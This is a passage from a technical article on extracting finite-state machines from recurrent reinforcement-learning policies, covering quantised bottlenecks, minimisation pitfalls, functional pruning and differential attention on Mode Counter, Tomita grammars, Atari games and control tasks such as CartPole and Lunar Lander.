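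Two groupings of the states in the T-maze table meet both conditions: {1}, {2, 3, 4}, {5}, {6} and {1, 4}, {2, 3}, {5}, {6}. Both give four states, and the recordings don't determine whether state 4 belongs with state 1 or with states 2 and 3. This can't happen with a complete table, because if 1 is equivalent to 4 and 4 to 2, then 1 is equivalent to 2. The same inference fails for compatibility, since a blank is compatible with anything.

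Merging can also create behaviour that nobody recorded. Merging states 2 and 3 turns the single corridor step between them into a loop, so the machine will move down a corridor of any length and then turn right.

Blanks also make it much harder to find the smallest machine. According to the documentation for *MeMin*, a minimisation tool from Saarland University, the problem is efficiently solvable for complete tables but NP-complete for incomplete ones, so no known algorithm solves every incomplete case quickly. Ebersole and Lecoq left the final choice of sets to an engineer, who typed in candidates for the computer to check.

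The README that Ecosyste.ms reproduces reports that the score for a simulated lunar lander fell from 198 to 115 when minimisation reduced 1,502 states to 52. Minimisation couldn't change performance if the minimised machine were equivalent to the original table on every possible input. That table had 1,165 observation codes and therefore about 1.75 million cells, and each recorded step can fill at most one of them. The README doesn't explain the drop, and chance differences between test runs may account for part of it, but wrongly filled blanks are an obvious possible cause.

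Running the network can also fill the blanks, because it defines a next code for every combination of codes, including those that never occur. Hudák and colleagues obtain the entries of a controller by passing memory nodes and observations through their network. This removes the guesswork, but the table then includes the network's responses to situations it was never trained for, which was also the problem with applying L\* to policies.

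Koul and colleagues minimise the states first and then the observations. They merge two observation codes if both cause the same transition from every state, which means their columns in the transition table are identical. In the four-state machine for the T-maze, an extra code for "corridor seen in dim light" would have the same column as "corridor", so the two would be merged. A bottleneck trained to rebuild the features tends to keep such distinctions because it has no information about which of them affect the policy's actions.

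The minimised machine may be harder to interpret. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) warn in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that minimisation can merge states with different meanings, and they start their analysis from the unminimised machine.

### Three ways of using memory

Koul and colleagues designed a family of tasks called Mode Counter to test whether extraction reveals how a policy uses its memory. The environment has four modes, and at every step the agent must choose the action that matches the current one. Each mode lasts a fixed number of steps before the environment switches to another. The agent observes only a number between 0 and 1. At certain steps, the quarter of the range containing this number indicates the mode, and at all other steps the number is random.

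There are three versions:

- In Amnesia, every mode lasts one step and every observation gives it away. The best policy is reactive, which means that its action depends only on the current observation.
- In Blind, the observations contain no information, but the modes follow a fixed sequence. The best policy is open-loop, which means that its actions depend only on how many steps have passed.
- In Tracker, the next mode is random and only the observation at its first step gives it away. The agent must remember the mode, count how long it has lasted, and ignore the observations in between.

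The smallest machine for Amnesia has four states, one for each action. The smallest machines for Blind and Tracker have ten, because they also have to count steps within a mode and so need a state for each combination of mode and step. Modes that last one, two, three and four steps, for example, would give ten combinations.

The policies were GRU networks with eight memory values and four features. They learned by imitating the known best policy and matched it perfectly on the training data. Koul and colleagues then tried bottlenecks with four and eight units for the hidden state and for the features:

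| Task | Units for hidden state, features | Score on insertion | Score after any fine-tuning | States before minimisation | States after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesia | all four combinations | 98–100% | 100% | 6–7 | 4 |
| Blind | all four combinations | 78–100% | 100% | 12–15 | 10 |
| Tracker | 4, 4 | 98% | 98% | 58 | 50 |
| Tracker | 4, 8 | 99% | 100% | 23 | 10 |
| Tracker | 8, 4 | 98% | 100% | 91 | 10 |
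| Tracker | 8, 8 | 99% | 100% | 85 | 10 |

For one of the Blind settings, the paper lists 5 states before minimisation and 10 after, which is impossible because minimisation never adds states. The README that Ecosyste.ms reproduces gives 15 for the first number, so the 5 is almost certainly a misprint.

The procedure recovered the known smallest machine exactly in eleven of the twelve settings. These machines show how each policy uses memory. In the machine for Blind, the six to eight observation codes have merged into one, so the observations can't influence the policy. In the machine for Amnesia, the current observation alone determines the next state, so the past has no influence. Koul and colleagues later found both patterns in policies for Atari games.

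The exception is Tracker with four units in each bottleneck. When Koul and colleagues inserted either bottleneck alone, the policy still performed perfectly. With both, it scored 98%, and fine-tuning didn't raise the score. They conclude that the errors of the two bottlenecks add up. Despite the 98% score, the minimised machine has five times as many states as it should.

Minimisation can explain this disproportion. Suppose a mode lasts three steps and the correct machine passes through states a, b and c. After one unusual observation, the quantised network goes from a to a slightly different state, b′. It still chooses the right action in b′ and in the next state, c′, but then misses the change of mode. Minimisation can't merge c with c′ because they lead to different actions later. It can't merge b with b′ either, because they lead to c and c′. If several codes stand for a and only some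 of them lead to b′, those must stay separate from the others too. A single wrong transition thus prevents mergers all the way back along the paths that lead to it.

The number of states before minimisation does not predict this failure. The setting with 91 states shrank to the correct ten because each of the 91 behaved like one of the ten, while the setting that failed started with only 58.

### The same effect in the Tomita grammars

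Koul and colleagues saw the effect again with the Tomita grammars. They treated each grammar as a policy with two actions, "accept" and "reject", and trained GRU networks with ten memory values on strings of up to 50 symbols. On 100 test strings, every network scored 100% except the one for grammar 6, which scored 99%. The inputs are only 0 and 1, so the networks needed a bottleneck only for the hidden state.

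| Grammar | Smallest DFA | 8 units: states before and after | Accuracy | 16 units: states before and after | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 13, 2 | 100% | 28, 2 | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 13, 3 | 100% | 14, 3 | 100% |
| 3 | 5 | 34, 5 | 100% | 39, 5 | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 17, 4 | 100% | 18, 4 | 100% |
| 5 | 4 | 192, 115 | 96% | 316, 4 | 100% |
| 6 | 3 | 100, 12 | 98% | 518, 11 | 99% |
| 7 | 5 | 25, 5 | 100% | 107, 5 | 100% |

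For grammar 5, the machine with eight code units got four of the 100 test strings wrong and had 115 states. With sixteen units it made no mistakes, and minimisation reduced its 316 states to the correct four. The paper states that all minimised machines except the one for grammar 6 match the known ones, but for grammar 5 this is true only with sixteen units.

The errors behind the 115 states may have been very rare. Strings of 1 to 50 symbols average about 25, so if the memory went wrong at random about once in 600 symbols and stayed wrong, about four strings in a hundred would end with the memory wrong.

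Errors stay in the memory in grammars 5 and 6, which probably explains why only these two caused trouble. In their automata, no symbol leads from two different states to the same one, so once the network is in the wrong state, later symbols can't correct it. The automata for the other five grammars each have a rejecting state that no string can leave. An error no longer matters once both the correct memory and the faulty one have reached that state.

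Grammar 6 is harder to judge because its network misclassified one test string even before the bottleneck was added. The eleven states found with sixteen units may therefore accurately describe a slightly faulty network. The network for grammar 5 classified every test string correctly, so the 111 extra states must come from the bottleneck.

In these experiments, the size of an extracted machine was an unreliable measure of how complicated the policy was. Without the known answer, a reader could easily have taken the 115-state machine as evidence of an elaborate strategy. The 96% accuracy doesn't rule this out, because an approximate copy of an elaborate strategy might score the same. Extracting the machine again with a larger code is a better test, and here it produced a smaller machine.

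### Training a discrete memory from the start

In principle, one could train a network with three-valued memory units directly, without training a continuous network first. Koul and colleagues found this quite difficult on non-trivial problems in general, not only on Atari games, even where an ordinary recurrent network learned relatively easily.

The T-maze illustrates one difficulty. Take a controller with two memory nodes that updates its memory at random. Let $a$ be the probability that it is in node 1 after a left cue, and $b$ the same probability after a right cue. At each of the nine corridor cells, it keeps its node with probability $k$ and otherwise switches. At the junction, it turns right with probability $r_0$ in node 0 and $r_1$ in node 1, and otherwise turns left. Its chance of a correct turn is

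$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(b-a)\,(r_1-r_0)\,(2k-1)^9.$$

If the controller acts the same way in both nodes, $r_1 - r_0$ is 0, and no improvement to the memory raises the chance of success. If the memory doesn't depend on the cue, $b - a$ is 0, and no change to the actions helps. The last factor reduces the gain when the controller forgets. With $k = 0.6$ it is about 0.0000005, so a controller gains almost nothing even if it stores the cue perfectly and would turn correctly if it remembered it. An ordinary recurrent network also has to learn to store and use the cue, but a gated unit can carry a value nearly unchanged from one step to the next, which makes the last factor less of a problem. The formula fits the results of Li and colleagues, whose directly trained discrete memory learned the ten-step maze but never the hundred-step one.

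On the other hand, the formula is smooth in all five probabilities, so gradient descent can adjust them without any straight-through trick. Researchers trained finite-state controllers this way long before anyone extracted them from deep networks. *Learning Finite-State Controllers for Partially Observable Environments* (an older paper, posted online in 2013) describes an algorithm that learns a controller with a chosen number of nodes from experience alone. It converges to a local optimum, which may be far from the best controller of that size. *Scaling Internal-State Policy-Gradient Methods for POMDPs* (dated 2025, but written in about 2002) compares three such algorithms. The one that makes full use of a known model solved problems ten times larger than competing methods could, on an ordinary desktop computer. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) also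 adjusts a controller's probabilities by gradient, using the value of the Markov chain that the controller and the POMDP form together. The methods in all three papers rely on a manageable set of observations, which a policy that sees raw images doesn't have.

For formal languages, *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) gives the network an explicit set of learned states, each represented by a vector. At every symbol, the network computes a probability of moving to each state. A temperature setting controls how strongly the probabilities concentrate on the most likely state, and as the temperature approaches 0, the transitions become exactly those of a DFA. According to the later version, *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions* (2022), this exact match applies to networks with no memory besides these states. Networks trained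 on regular languages commonly behaved like a DFA even at the standard temperature of 1. The automaton can then be extracted from the trained network without grouping hidden states afterwards.

*Remember what you did?* (2026) introduces CAMP, a robot policy that uses a discrete code for a different reason. An LSTM summarises the robot's past in its hidden state, which CAMP replaces with the nearest vector from a learned list before choosing an action. Training again uses a straight-through gradient. CAMP's developers report that the policy generalised worse when the action network received the continuous hidden state instead. In one simulated task, the robot has to swap two blocks, but halfway through it can no longer see where they started. CAMP succeeded in 92% of 50 trials, compared with 48% for a similar policy without memory.

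CAMP also trains its networks in stages. The LSTM first learns to reconstruct the robot's earlier actions, then is kept fixed while the action network learns, and only afterwards are both trained together. If everything is trained together from the start, the hidden state keeps only what is useful for the next action and loses information about the more distant past. The result still isn't a finite-state machine, because the action network receives only the discrete code but the LSTM updates its memory from the continuous hidden state. Two histories with the same code can therefore lead to different codes later.

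## Atari policies: small machines and what they hid

Nobody knows in advance what the smallest correct machine for a video game looks like, so researchers can't check an extracted machine against the right answer as they could for Mode Counter and the Tomita grammars. Koul and colleagues applied quantised bottlenecks to recurrent policies for six Atari games, and some of the resulting machines were small enough to draw. In 2021, Danesh and colleagues, including Koul and Fern, argued that these small machines hide how a policy makes its decisions. They examined the large, unminimised machines instead and came to a different conclusion about Pong.

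### Six games that always play out the same way

The six games were Pong, Freeway, Bowling, Boxing, Breakout and Space Invaders. Researchers run them in the Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets a program control an emulated Atari 2600 console. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) explain that almost all its games are deterministic, meaning that each game always starts from the same state and the same sequence of actions always has the same outcome. Koul and colleagues used the deterministic versions, so a policy that always picks the same action in the same situation plays an identical game every time.

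The network receives each image in greyscale at 80 by 80 pixels. Four convolutional layers turn the image into 100 features, which go into a GRU with 32 memory values. Koul and colleagues trained the networks with A3C, a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from several copies of the game at once. The bottlenecks were much larger than before, with 64 or 128 code units for the hidden state and 100 or 400 for the features.

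Ordinary recordings of a deterministic game would train the bottlenecks on the same frames over and over, so Koul and colleagues let the policy play normally for a random number of steps and then made it choose a random action with probability 0.3 at each later step. They found that bottlenecks trained on these noisy recordings were more robust.

The ranges in the table cover the four combinations of code sizes:

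| Game | Network's score | Score on insertion | Score after fine-tuning | States before minimisation | States after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | not needed | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | not needed | 26–49 | 24–33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94–98 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 |
| Breakout | 773 | 25–85 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 365–520 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 |

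The smallest Pong machine went from 373 states to three and still won every point.

Breakout lost the largest share of its score, nearly half, and Koul and colleagues traced the loss to one moment in the game. After clearing the first board of bricks, the player must press the fire button to continue. The network with bottlenecks never learned to do this and waited until the game timed out. Training a bottleneck reduces its average error over all the recorded vectors, so a moment that comes up once in a long game hardly affects that average, even if it greatly affects the score. Koul and colleagues also attribute the loss in Space Invaders to rare situations, but don't name a particular one.

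Minimisation didn't change the score in any of the 24 settings. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the minimised machine reproduces every recorded transition and so, in a deterministic game, repeats the recorded run from beginning to end. It never reaches a combination of state and observation that was blank in the table, so a wrongly filled blank can't lower its score.

### What the small machines seemed to show

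The smallest Pong machine has three states, one for each action, and ten observation codes. Each code leads to the same state regardless of the previous state, so the current image alone determines the action. Koul and colleagues concluded that the policy is reactive, like the one for Amnesia.

The machines that Koul and colleagues extracted for Freeway and Bowling ignore the screen. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and the machine moves up at every step. This earns 21 points, while Koul and colleagues list a score of 30.3 for DQN, a well-known game-playing network. The machine accurately describes a policy that never learned to dodge traffic. The Bowling machine plays an opening sequence of actions and then repeats a loop, which Koul and colleagues say is not obvious from watching the policy play.

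The evidence for these two open-loop readings is strong. Even before minimisation, the feature bottleneck in Koul and colleagues' networks gave every image the same code, so the GRU received the same input at every step. The policy still matched the original score without any fine-tuning.

The policy's actions may still have changed. The minimised Bowling machine has 33 states with 64 code units for the hidden state, but 24 states with 128. Both machines have only one observation code, so each runs through a fixed list of actions. The smallest machine for a given list always has the same size, so the two machines must follow different lists, although both score 60.

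For Breakout, Space Invaders and Boxing, Koul and colleagues concluded from the transitions that the policies use both memory and observations. They didn't try to work out what the individual states mean.

### How minimisation obscures decisions

Danesh and colleagues tried to interpret the minimised machines and found it very difficult, because single states covered situations that a person would keep apart. In a machine for Ms. Pac-Man, one state responds to four different images: one from early in the game before all the ghosts are out, one with no ghost nearby, one with a ghost very close, and one from near the end, when few rewards are left. The minimisation procedure does not ensure that the situations it merges resemble each other.

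Minimisation can also make a policy look more dependent on the screen than the recordings show. Suppose a recording has just five steps:

| Step | Observation | State reached | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 1 | up |
| 2 | b | 2 | up |
| 3 | c | 3 | down |
| 4 | d | 4 | up |
| 5 | e | 5 | down |

The states of this machine form a single chain. Each has only one recorded successor, so there are no decision points, which are states where different observations lead to different next states. Because no observation occurs twice, no two transitions conflict, and minimisation can merge the three "up" states into one and the two "down" states into another. From the merged "up" state, b leads back to "up", while c and e lead to "down". Merging has therefore created a decision point, although the recording never showed the policy choosing between two continuations.

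Similarly, one machine that Danesh and colleagues extracted for Boxing has 1,274 states and 1,270 observation codes, almost one code per state, and no decision points. Its minimised version has 19 states, all of them decision points. Every state is also a decision point in their other minimised Atari machines, except one for Bowling, where three of the four states are.

### Reading the machine without minimising it

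Danesh and colleagues therefore start from the unminimised machine and simplify only the drawing, with four reductions:

- Sequence reduction replaces a chain of states without branches by a single dotted arrow, labelled with the number of steps.
- Loop unrolling writes out a loop as a plain sequence if the policy always goes round it the same number of times. To find the number, Danesh and colleagues run the policy again and count its visits to each state.
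- Parallel reduction combines several arrows between the same two states into one, labelled with the number of observations it covers.
- Startup and termination reduction hides the stretches at the beginning and end of a game in which actions have no effect. A person has to mark where these stretches lie.

The states that remain in the drawing are the decision points.

Unlike the other three, loop unrolling assumes that the timing in the recorded game never changes. For example, a machine might stay in one state while the ball is far away and leave it when the ball comes near. If the ball always takes six steps to arrive, unrolling replaces that state with a fixed sequence of six steps. Danesh and colleagues argue that such a loop only appears to involve a decision. That is true of the recorded game, but if the ball took seven steps, the original machine would wait for it, while the unrolled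 one would move on after six.

To find out what triggers a decision, Danesh and colleagues developed differential attention. It compares two images, $o_1$ and $o_2$, that lead from the same decision point to different next states, and measures how much each pixel contributes to the difference between their codes. It builds on integrated gradients, a method that explains a network's output $f$ for an image $o$ by comparing it with a baseline image $o_b$. The contribution of pixel $i$ is

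$$\mathrm{IG}_i[f](o,o_b) = (o_i - o_{b,i})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial o_i}\big(o_b + t\,(o-o_b)\big)\,dt,$$

which is the change in the pixel times the average effect of that pixel on $f$ as one image gradually turns into the other. The contributions of all the pixels add up to the full difference in output, $f(o)-f(o_b)$.

The baseline is usually a blank or random image. Danesh and colleagues use the second observation instead, and for $f$ they take the value of one unit of the observation code just before rounding. The contributions then satisfy

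$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i[f](o_1,o_2) = f(o_1)-f(o_2).$$

For example, a unit might have the value 0.8 for the first image and −0.7 for the second, which round to 1 and −1. The pixel contributions add up to the difference between the two values, 1.5. If the pixels around the ball account for 1.2 of this, the ball's position is the main reason for the different codes. Danesh and colleagues calculate such a map for every unit whose rounded value differs between the two images, and average the sizes of the contributions.

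The factor $o_i - o_{b,i}$ gives any pixel with the same value in both images a contribution of zero, however much the network relies on that pixel. Differential attention can thus explain why two images received different codes, but it can't identify everything in the image that the policy uses.

The maps often highlighted differences that seemed irrelevant to the game, and the branches after a decision point often looked similar. Danesh and colleagues suspected that many of the decisions didn't matter. They compared them to those of a driver who chooses between two equally good routes to a shop by checking whether the temperature is an even or odd number. The driver's choice depends on the temperature, but always taking the same route would work just as well.

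They tested this suspicion with functional pruning:

1. Run the machine several times and count how often it takes each branch.
2. At a decision point, remove the least-used branch. Whenever the machine would have taken it, send the machine down the most-used branch instead.
3. Play the game with the modified machine and measure the score.
4. If the score drops by more than a set tolerance, restore the branch. Otherwise, remove it for good.
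5. Repeat this with the next least-used branch, and then with the other decision points, working from the start of the machine to its end.

Pruning is meant to show which decisions the score depends on. Unlike minimisation, it can change the policy's behaviour.

### Every decision point disappears

Danesh and colleagues studied seven deterministic games, replacing Freeway with Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest. They extracted two machines per game, with 32 and 64 code units for the hidden state and 50 and 100 for the features. The table gives the smaller code's result first:

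| Game | Score | States | Decision points | States after pruning | Decision points after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 60 | 608, 630 | 5, 5 | 530, 546 | 0, 0 |
| Boxing | 100 | 1,274, 1,097 | 0, 0 | 1,274, 1,097 | 0, 0 |
| Breakout | 404 | 2,479, 1,659 | 4, 5 | 2,365, 1,598 | 0, 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,060 | 728, 895 | 43, 34 | 612, 776 | 0, 0 |
| Pong | 21 | 383, 384 | 0, 2 | 383, 271 | 0, 0 |
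| Seaquest | 2,580 | 2,167, 2,244 | 46, 18 | 1,679, 1,834 | 0, 0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,700, 1,914 | 102, 35 | 1,314, 1,832 | 0, 0 |

Decision points were rare even before pruning. The Bowling machine with 630 states had five, and the most in any game was 102, in Space Invaders. Pruning removed all of them without lowering any scores, and the larger Ms. Pac-Man machine gained 20 points. Danesh and colleagues call such policies "pruned open-loop policies", because the original machine may respond to observations but a fixed sequence of actions does just as well. Decision points survived in all three physical control tasks they also studied, so pruning doesn't always remove them all.

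They repeated the analysis on policies trained with R2D2, a more recent algorithm for recurrent networks. Some of these played far better, scoring at least 381,000 points in Seaquest and 51,000 in Space Invaders, and pruning still removed all their decision points without hurting performance. The paper states that R2D2 outperformed A3C in every game, but its figures show ties in Pong and Boxing and a much lower score in Bowling, where R2D2 scored 18 or 19 and A3C scored 60.

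### Even and odd rounds in Pong

The larger Pong machine contains an example of these unnecessary decisions. The network wins every point with a "kill shot" that the opponent can't return, but the shots aren't all identical. The drawing of the reduced machine shows an opening sequence that leads to a single decision point, state 197, although the paper's table of results lists two. The machine enters state 197 once per point and then follows one of three loops.

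Danesh and colleagues compared two almost identical images, one that sends the machine to state 275 and one that sends it to state 352. Differential attention highlighted the area around the ball and the tips of the paddles, and a closer look showed that the ball was in a very slightly different place. This happens because the game starts the ball from a minutely different position in even and odd rounds. The difference persists until the machine reaches state 197, where it determines which loop comes next.

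When Danesh and colleagues removed every branch except the one to state 275, the machine shrank from 384 states to 271 and still won 21 to 0. The same sequence of actions therefore wins both even and odd rounds, and the network had learned separate routines for situations that didn't require them. This suggests that the policy wasn't checking the ball's position to aim its shot, although a person shown only the attention map could easily think it was.

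### Reactive or open-loop?

Koul and colleagues called their Pong policy reactive, but Danesh and colleagues found that a Pong policy can play without using the screen. The findings may differ partly because the two groups trained different networks, with four filters in the last convolutional layer in the first study and eight in the second. The Bowling policies also differ. In the first study, the bottleneck gave every image the same code, while the machines in the second study still have at least 12 observation codes after minimisation.

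But the two descriptions could both be correct for the same network. The five-step recording above fits a policy that goes up when it sees a, b or d and down when it sees c or e, but it also fits one that plays up, up, down, up, down whatever it sees. In a deterministic game, each time step always comes with the same image, and if every image is different, the image also reveals the time step. A policy could use either the image or the time step and produce the same game. Pong repeats itself from round to round, so there the position within the round takes the place of the time step.

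The numbers for Pong fit this explanation. Before minimisation, the machine that shrank to three states had 373 states and 372 observation codes, so most images appeared at only one point in the play. Ten codes remained after minimisation. If all ten had occurred in all three states, and each had always led to the same next state, they would have merged into three, one for each action. Most likely, they didn't because many codes occurred in only one or two of the states, which left gaps in the table. If so, the recordings don't show that a given image leads to the same action from every state, and the reactive reading partly reflects how minimisation treated the gaps.

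The open-loop reading has a similar weakness. In a deterministic game, replaying a deterministic policy's recorded actions gives the same score, even if the policy used every frame to choose them. If each frame has its own code, the unminimised machine for such a policy is also a straight line without decision points, like the one for Boxing. Decision points appear only when the machine returns to an earlier state and then continues differently. In Ms. Pac-Man, most branches came up only once in a game, so the machine is close to a transcript of the game.

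Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that open-loop solutions exist for any deterministic game, but reply that a network needn't learn one and that theirs didn't, since most of the machines had decision points before pruning. The pruning result shows more than that a recording can be played back, because redirecting a branch can take the game off its recorded path, and the score still has to hold up there. It shows that the policies' decisions were unnecessary in these games. Pruning doesn't test whether the networks would respond sensibly to the screen if a game went differently.

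Other studies of Pong agents suggest that the answer varies from one network to another. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) mapped which parts of the image affected an agent's decisions. While preparing its kill shot, the agent attended to little besides its own paddle, not even the ball. The paper concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's determinism, so attention maps had already suggested an open-loop strategy in this case. *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (Weitkamp and colleagues, 2019) describes a fully trained agent that hits the ball once per round, always in the same way after the initial round, and then retreats to a corner. It scored 21 in each of 100 games. A version with much less training followed the ball at every step and averaged 15.

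In contrast, *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports DQN agents that easily beat the opponent in the normal game but couldn't return the ball once the opponent was hidden. If hiding the opponent changed only the picture, these agents must have relied on the screen, because an open-loop policy would have kept winning. They probably needed to see the opponent because it follows the ball up and down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports that agents trained with another algorithm, PPO, use the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height, although attention maps highlight the ball as well as both paddles. The paper tests for this by altering the console's memory so that the opponent stands still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent.

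Another test is to disturb the timing at random. Machado and colleagues introduced "sticky actions", where at each step the environment repeats the previous action with some probability instead of carrying out the new one. They tested this on the Brute, an algorithm that searches for a good sequence of actions and then repeats it. In deterministic Space Invaders, the Brute scored 1,432 and DQN scored 673, so the Brute would have looked like the better player by score alone. With a repeat probability of 0.25, the Brute's score fell to 148, while DQN's barely changed, at 687.

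If a recurrent Pong policy kept winning with sticky actions, it would have to be responding to the screen, since a fixed list of actions would soon be out of step with the ball. A sharp drop in its score would be harder to interpret, because the policy might be following a fixed list, or it might respond to the screen but perform badly on images that weren't in its training data.

### When the game varies

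Danesh and colleagues also tried their method on stochastic Atari games, where chance makes each playthrough different, and it failed. The state sequences from different playthroughs overlapped a little, but most states appeared in only one. The result was a large collection of separate paths rather than a machine with a few decision points.

Danesh and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the method is inadequate and its bottlenecks or reductions need improvement. The other is that the machines accurately describe what the networks learned. On this view, a policy stores many more or less open-loop routines and responds to a new image by continuing the routine whose images most resemble it. They suggest that such networks would need better training methods.

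The results from the deterministic games make the first explanation plausible. Those games had nearly as many observation codes as states, so the bottlenecks were already giving almost every frame its own code. In a stochastic game, most frames are new, so codes this fine would produce mostly new states even if the policy followed a simple rule such as keeping the paddle level with the ball. In Space Invaders, the smaller code gave 102 decision points and the larger one 35, which suggests that a coarser code makes the machine return to the same states more often. Extracting machines from a stochastic game with smaller and smaller codes would help to separate the two explanations. If the paths began to merge while the score held steady, the codes would be the problem. If the score collapsed before the paths merged, that would be some evidence that the network depends on many separate routines.

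## Physical control: balancing, landing and rejecting disturbances

Danesh and colleagues also extracted machines for three simulated control tasks whose starting conditions vary at random: CartPole, Acrobot and Lunar Lander. A fixed list of actions can win a deterministic Atari game but can't balance a pole on its end. Any small tilt grows, so pushes that keep the pole upright from one starting position will topple it from another. As in Atari, the policies choose among a few actions, but they receive a short list of measurements, such as angles and speeds, instead of an image.

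They extracted two machines for each task, with different numbers of code units for the hidden state and the observation:

| Task | Code units (hidden state, observation) | States | Decision points | Score | After pruning: states, decision points, score | Minimised: states, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4, 4 | 7 | 6 | 500 | 4, 2, 500 | 3, 500 |
| CartPole | 8, 8 | 8 | 7 | 500 | 4, 2, 500 | 3, 500 |
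| Acrobot | 4, 4 | 12 | 9 | −77.1 | 4, 2, −80.7 | 3, −80 |
| Acrobot | 8, 8 | 42 | 79 | −77.1 | 4, 2, −79.9 | 3, −86 |
| Lunar Lander | 32, 32 | 1,426 | 195 | 180.4 | 1,387, 184, 172.2 | 41, 165 |
| Lunar Lander | 32, 64 | 1,389 | 249 | 204.9 | 1,321, 230, 197.3 | 19, 147 |

The highest possible score in CartPole is 500. In Acrobot, the policy loses a point at every step until it reaches the goal, so −77.1 means about 77 steps.

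### Balancing a pole and swinging up an arm

In CartPole, a pole stands on a hinge on top of a cart, and the policy pushes the cart left or right at every step. Functional pruning, which removes branches that the score doesn't depend on, leaves a machine with four states. The machine spends most of its time in two of them, one that pushes left and one that pushes right. It stays in the left state until the pole's rotational velocity passes a positive threshold, and then switches to the right state. By then the pole is tipping to the right, and pushing the cart right slows the pole down. The switch back to the left state depends on both the pole's velocity and its angle. No measurement affects where the other two states lead, and they are probably the first steps of an episode.

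Acrobot is an arm with two links that hangs from a fixed joint. The policy can only apply a torque of −1, 0 or +1 at the joint between the links, and it has to swing the tip up to a given height. The pruned machine again alternates between two states:

- The first applies a torque of −1, which drives both links upwards against gravity. It gives way to the second when the lower joint's velocity turns positive, which happens when the lower link can't rise any further.
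- The second applies a torque of +1, which adds to the pull of gravity as the arm swings back. It gives way to the first when the upper link's velocity turns positive, because that link has then reached its highest point on the other side.

Each round adds momentum, much as a child pumps a swing. Differential attention measures how much each input contributes to the choice between two branches. By this measure, the lower joint's velocity and the sine of the upper joint's angle mattered most in the first state.

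Neither task requires memory, because the measurements include all the angles and velocities. The CartPole machine may use some anyway, since its two switches depend on different measurements. This is weak evidence, though, because the pole is in different positions in each state and pruning changes each state's branches separately.

Pruning also changes the Acrobot machine's policy slightly, so it needs about three more steps to reach the goal. The smaller Acrobot machine had nine decision points before pruning. The swing-pumping strategy therefore describes the pruned policy, which does almost as well as the network, but the network itself may do something more complicated.

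The number of states alone is a poor guide to how readable a machine is. The minimised Acrobot machine has three states, one fewer than the pruned machine, but Danesh and colleagues couldn't find a clear description of how it works. Every state leads to every other, and eleven observation codes control the transitions, compared with three in the pruned machine.

### How the code size changes the machine

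The two Acrobot machines have the same score, but the larger code gives 42 states instead of 12 and 200 observation codes instead of 38. The paper lists nine decision points for the smaller code and 79 for the larger. Every decision point is a state, so a machine with 42 states can't have 79 of them. Either one of the two numbers is a misprint or the 79 counts something else.

It makes sense that a finer code would add decision points in this task. If the code divides an angle into nine ranges instead of three, a swing of the arm passes through nine codes instead of three, and small differences between swings determine which code appears at which step. The machine then leaves the same state by different branches on different swings.

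In Space Invaders, by contrast, the larger code gave fewer decision points, probably because the machine returned to the same states less often. A machine with 12 or 42 states still returns to them constantly, so a finer code adds branches. If this is right, the number of decision points should rise and then fall as the code grows, and the raw number depends on the code as much as on the policy.

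Pruning removed this dependence in both small tasks, leaving four states and two decision points for either code size. One pruned Acrobot machine has three observation codes and the other has five, but their matching state counts make the pruned count more trustworthy than the original.

### Landing

In Lunar Lander, the policy lands a craft by firing its main engine, left thruster, right thruster or nothing. Pruning reduced the extracted machines' decision points only from 195 to 184 with the smaller observation code and from 249 to 230 with the larger, and the scores fell by about eight points each time. These counts understate what pruning removed, because a state with five branches remains a decision point until four of them are gone. With the smaller code, for example, pruning removed 170 of the 1,150 observation codes.

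Danesh and colleagues conclude that observations play a strong strategic role in this policy. This is plausible, since a fixed list of thruster commands would hardly work from varying starts, but it doesn't mean that all 184 remaining decision points are necessary. A single run shows exactly how much a branch matters in a deterministic game, but landing scores vary with the starting conditions, so a few unlucky landings can make a useless branch look essential.

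The first decision point is easy to understand. The machine fires the main engine, the right thruster or the left thruster, depending mainly on the craft's horizontal and vertical velocity, to counter the craft's initial motion. At most later decision points, the choice depends mainly on the distance to the ground. Danesh and colleagues couldn't describe the whole machine concisely.

### Why the minimised machines score lower

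Minimisation isn't supposed to change a machine's behaviour, but the minimised Lunar Lander machines scored 15 and 58 points less than the originals. This was a bigger drop than pruning caused, even though pruning changes behaviour on purpose. The minimised Acrobot machines scored 3 and 9 points less. Danesh and colleagues don't explain these losses.

Wrongly filled blanks in the transition table are a likely cause, although this is an inference. Koul and colleagues build the table only from recorded transitions, so some entries are left blank. The minimised machines for deterministic Atari games never reached a blank, but a machine controlling a landing from a new starting position can reach many.

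The sizes of the tables fit this explanation. In both tasks, the machine with the larger table lost more:

| Task | Cells in the table (states × observation codes) | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 126 | 0 |
| CartPole | 464 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 456 | −2.9 |
| Acrobot | 8,400 | −8.9 |
| Lunar Lander | 1.64 million | −15.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 2.00 million | −57.9 |

New landings can also produce observation codes that aren't in the table, so the machine needs a fallback rule. Chance differences between test landings may explain part of the loss, but all four scores fell, as did the Lunar Lander score in the README for Koul and colleagues' code. Counting how often the minimised machine reaches a blank, and comparing landings with and without blanks, would show whether blanks explain the loss.

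### A platform that can't hold still

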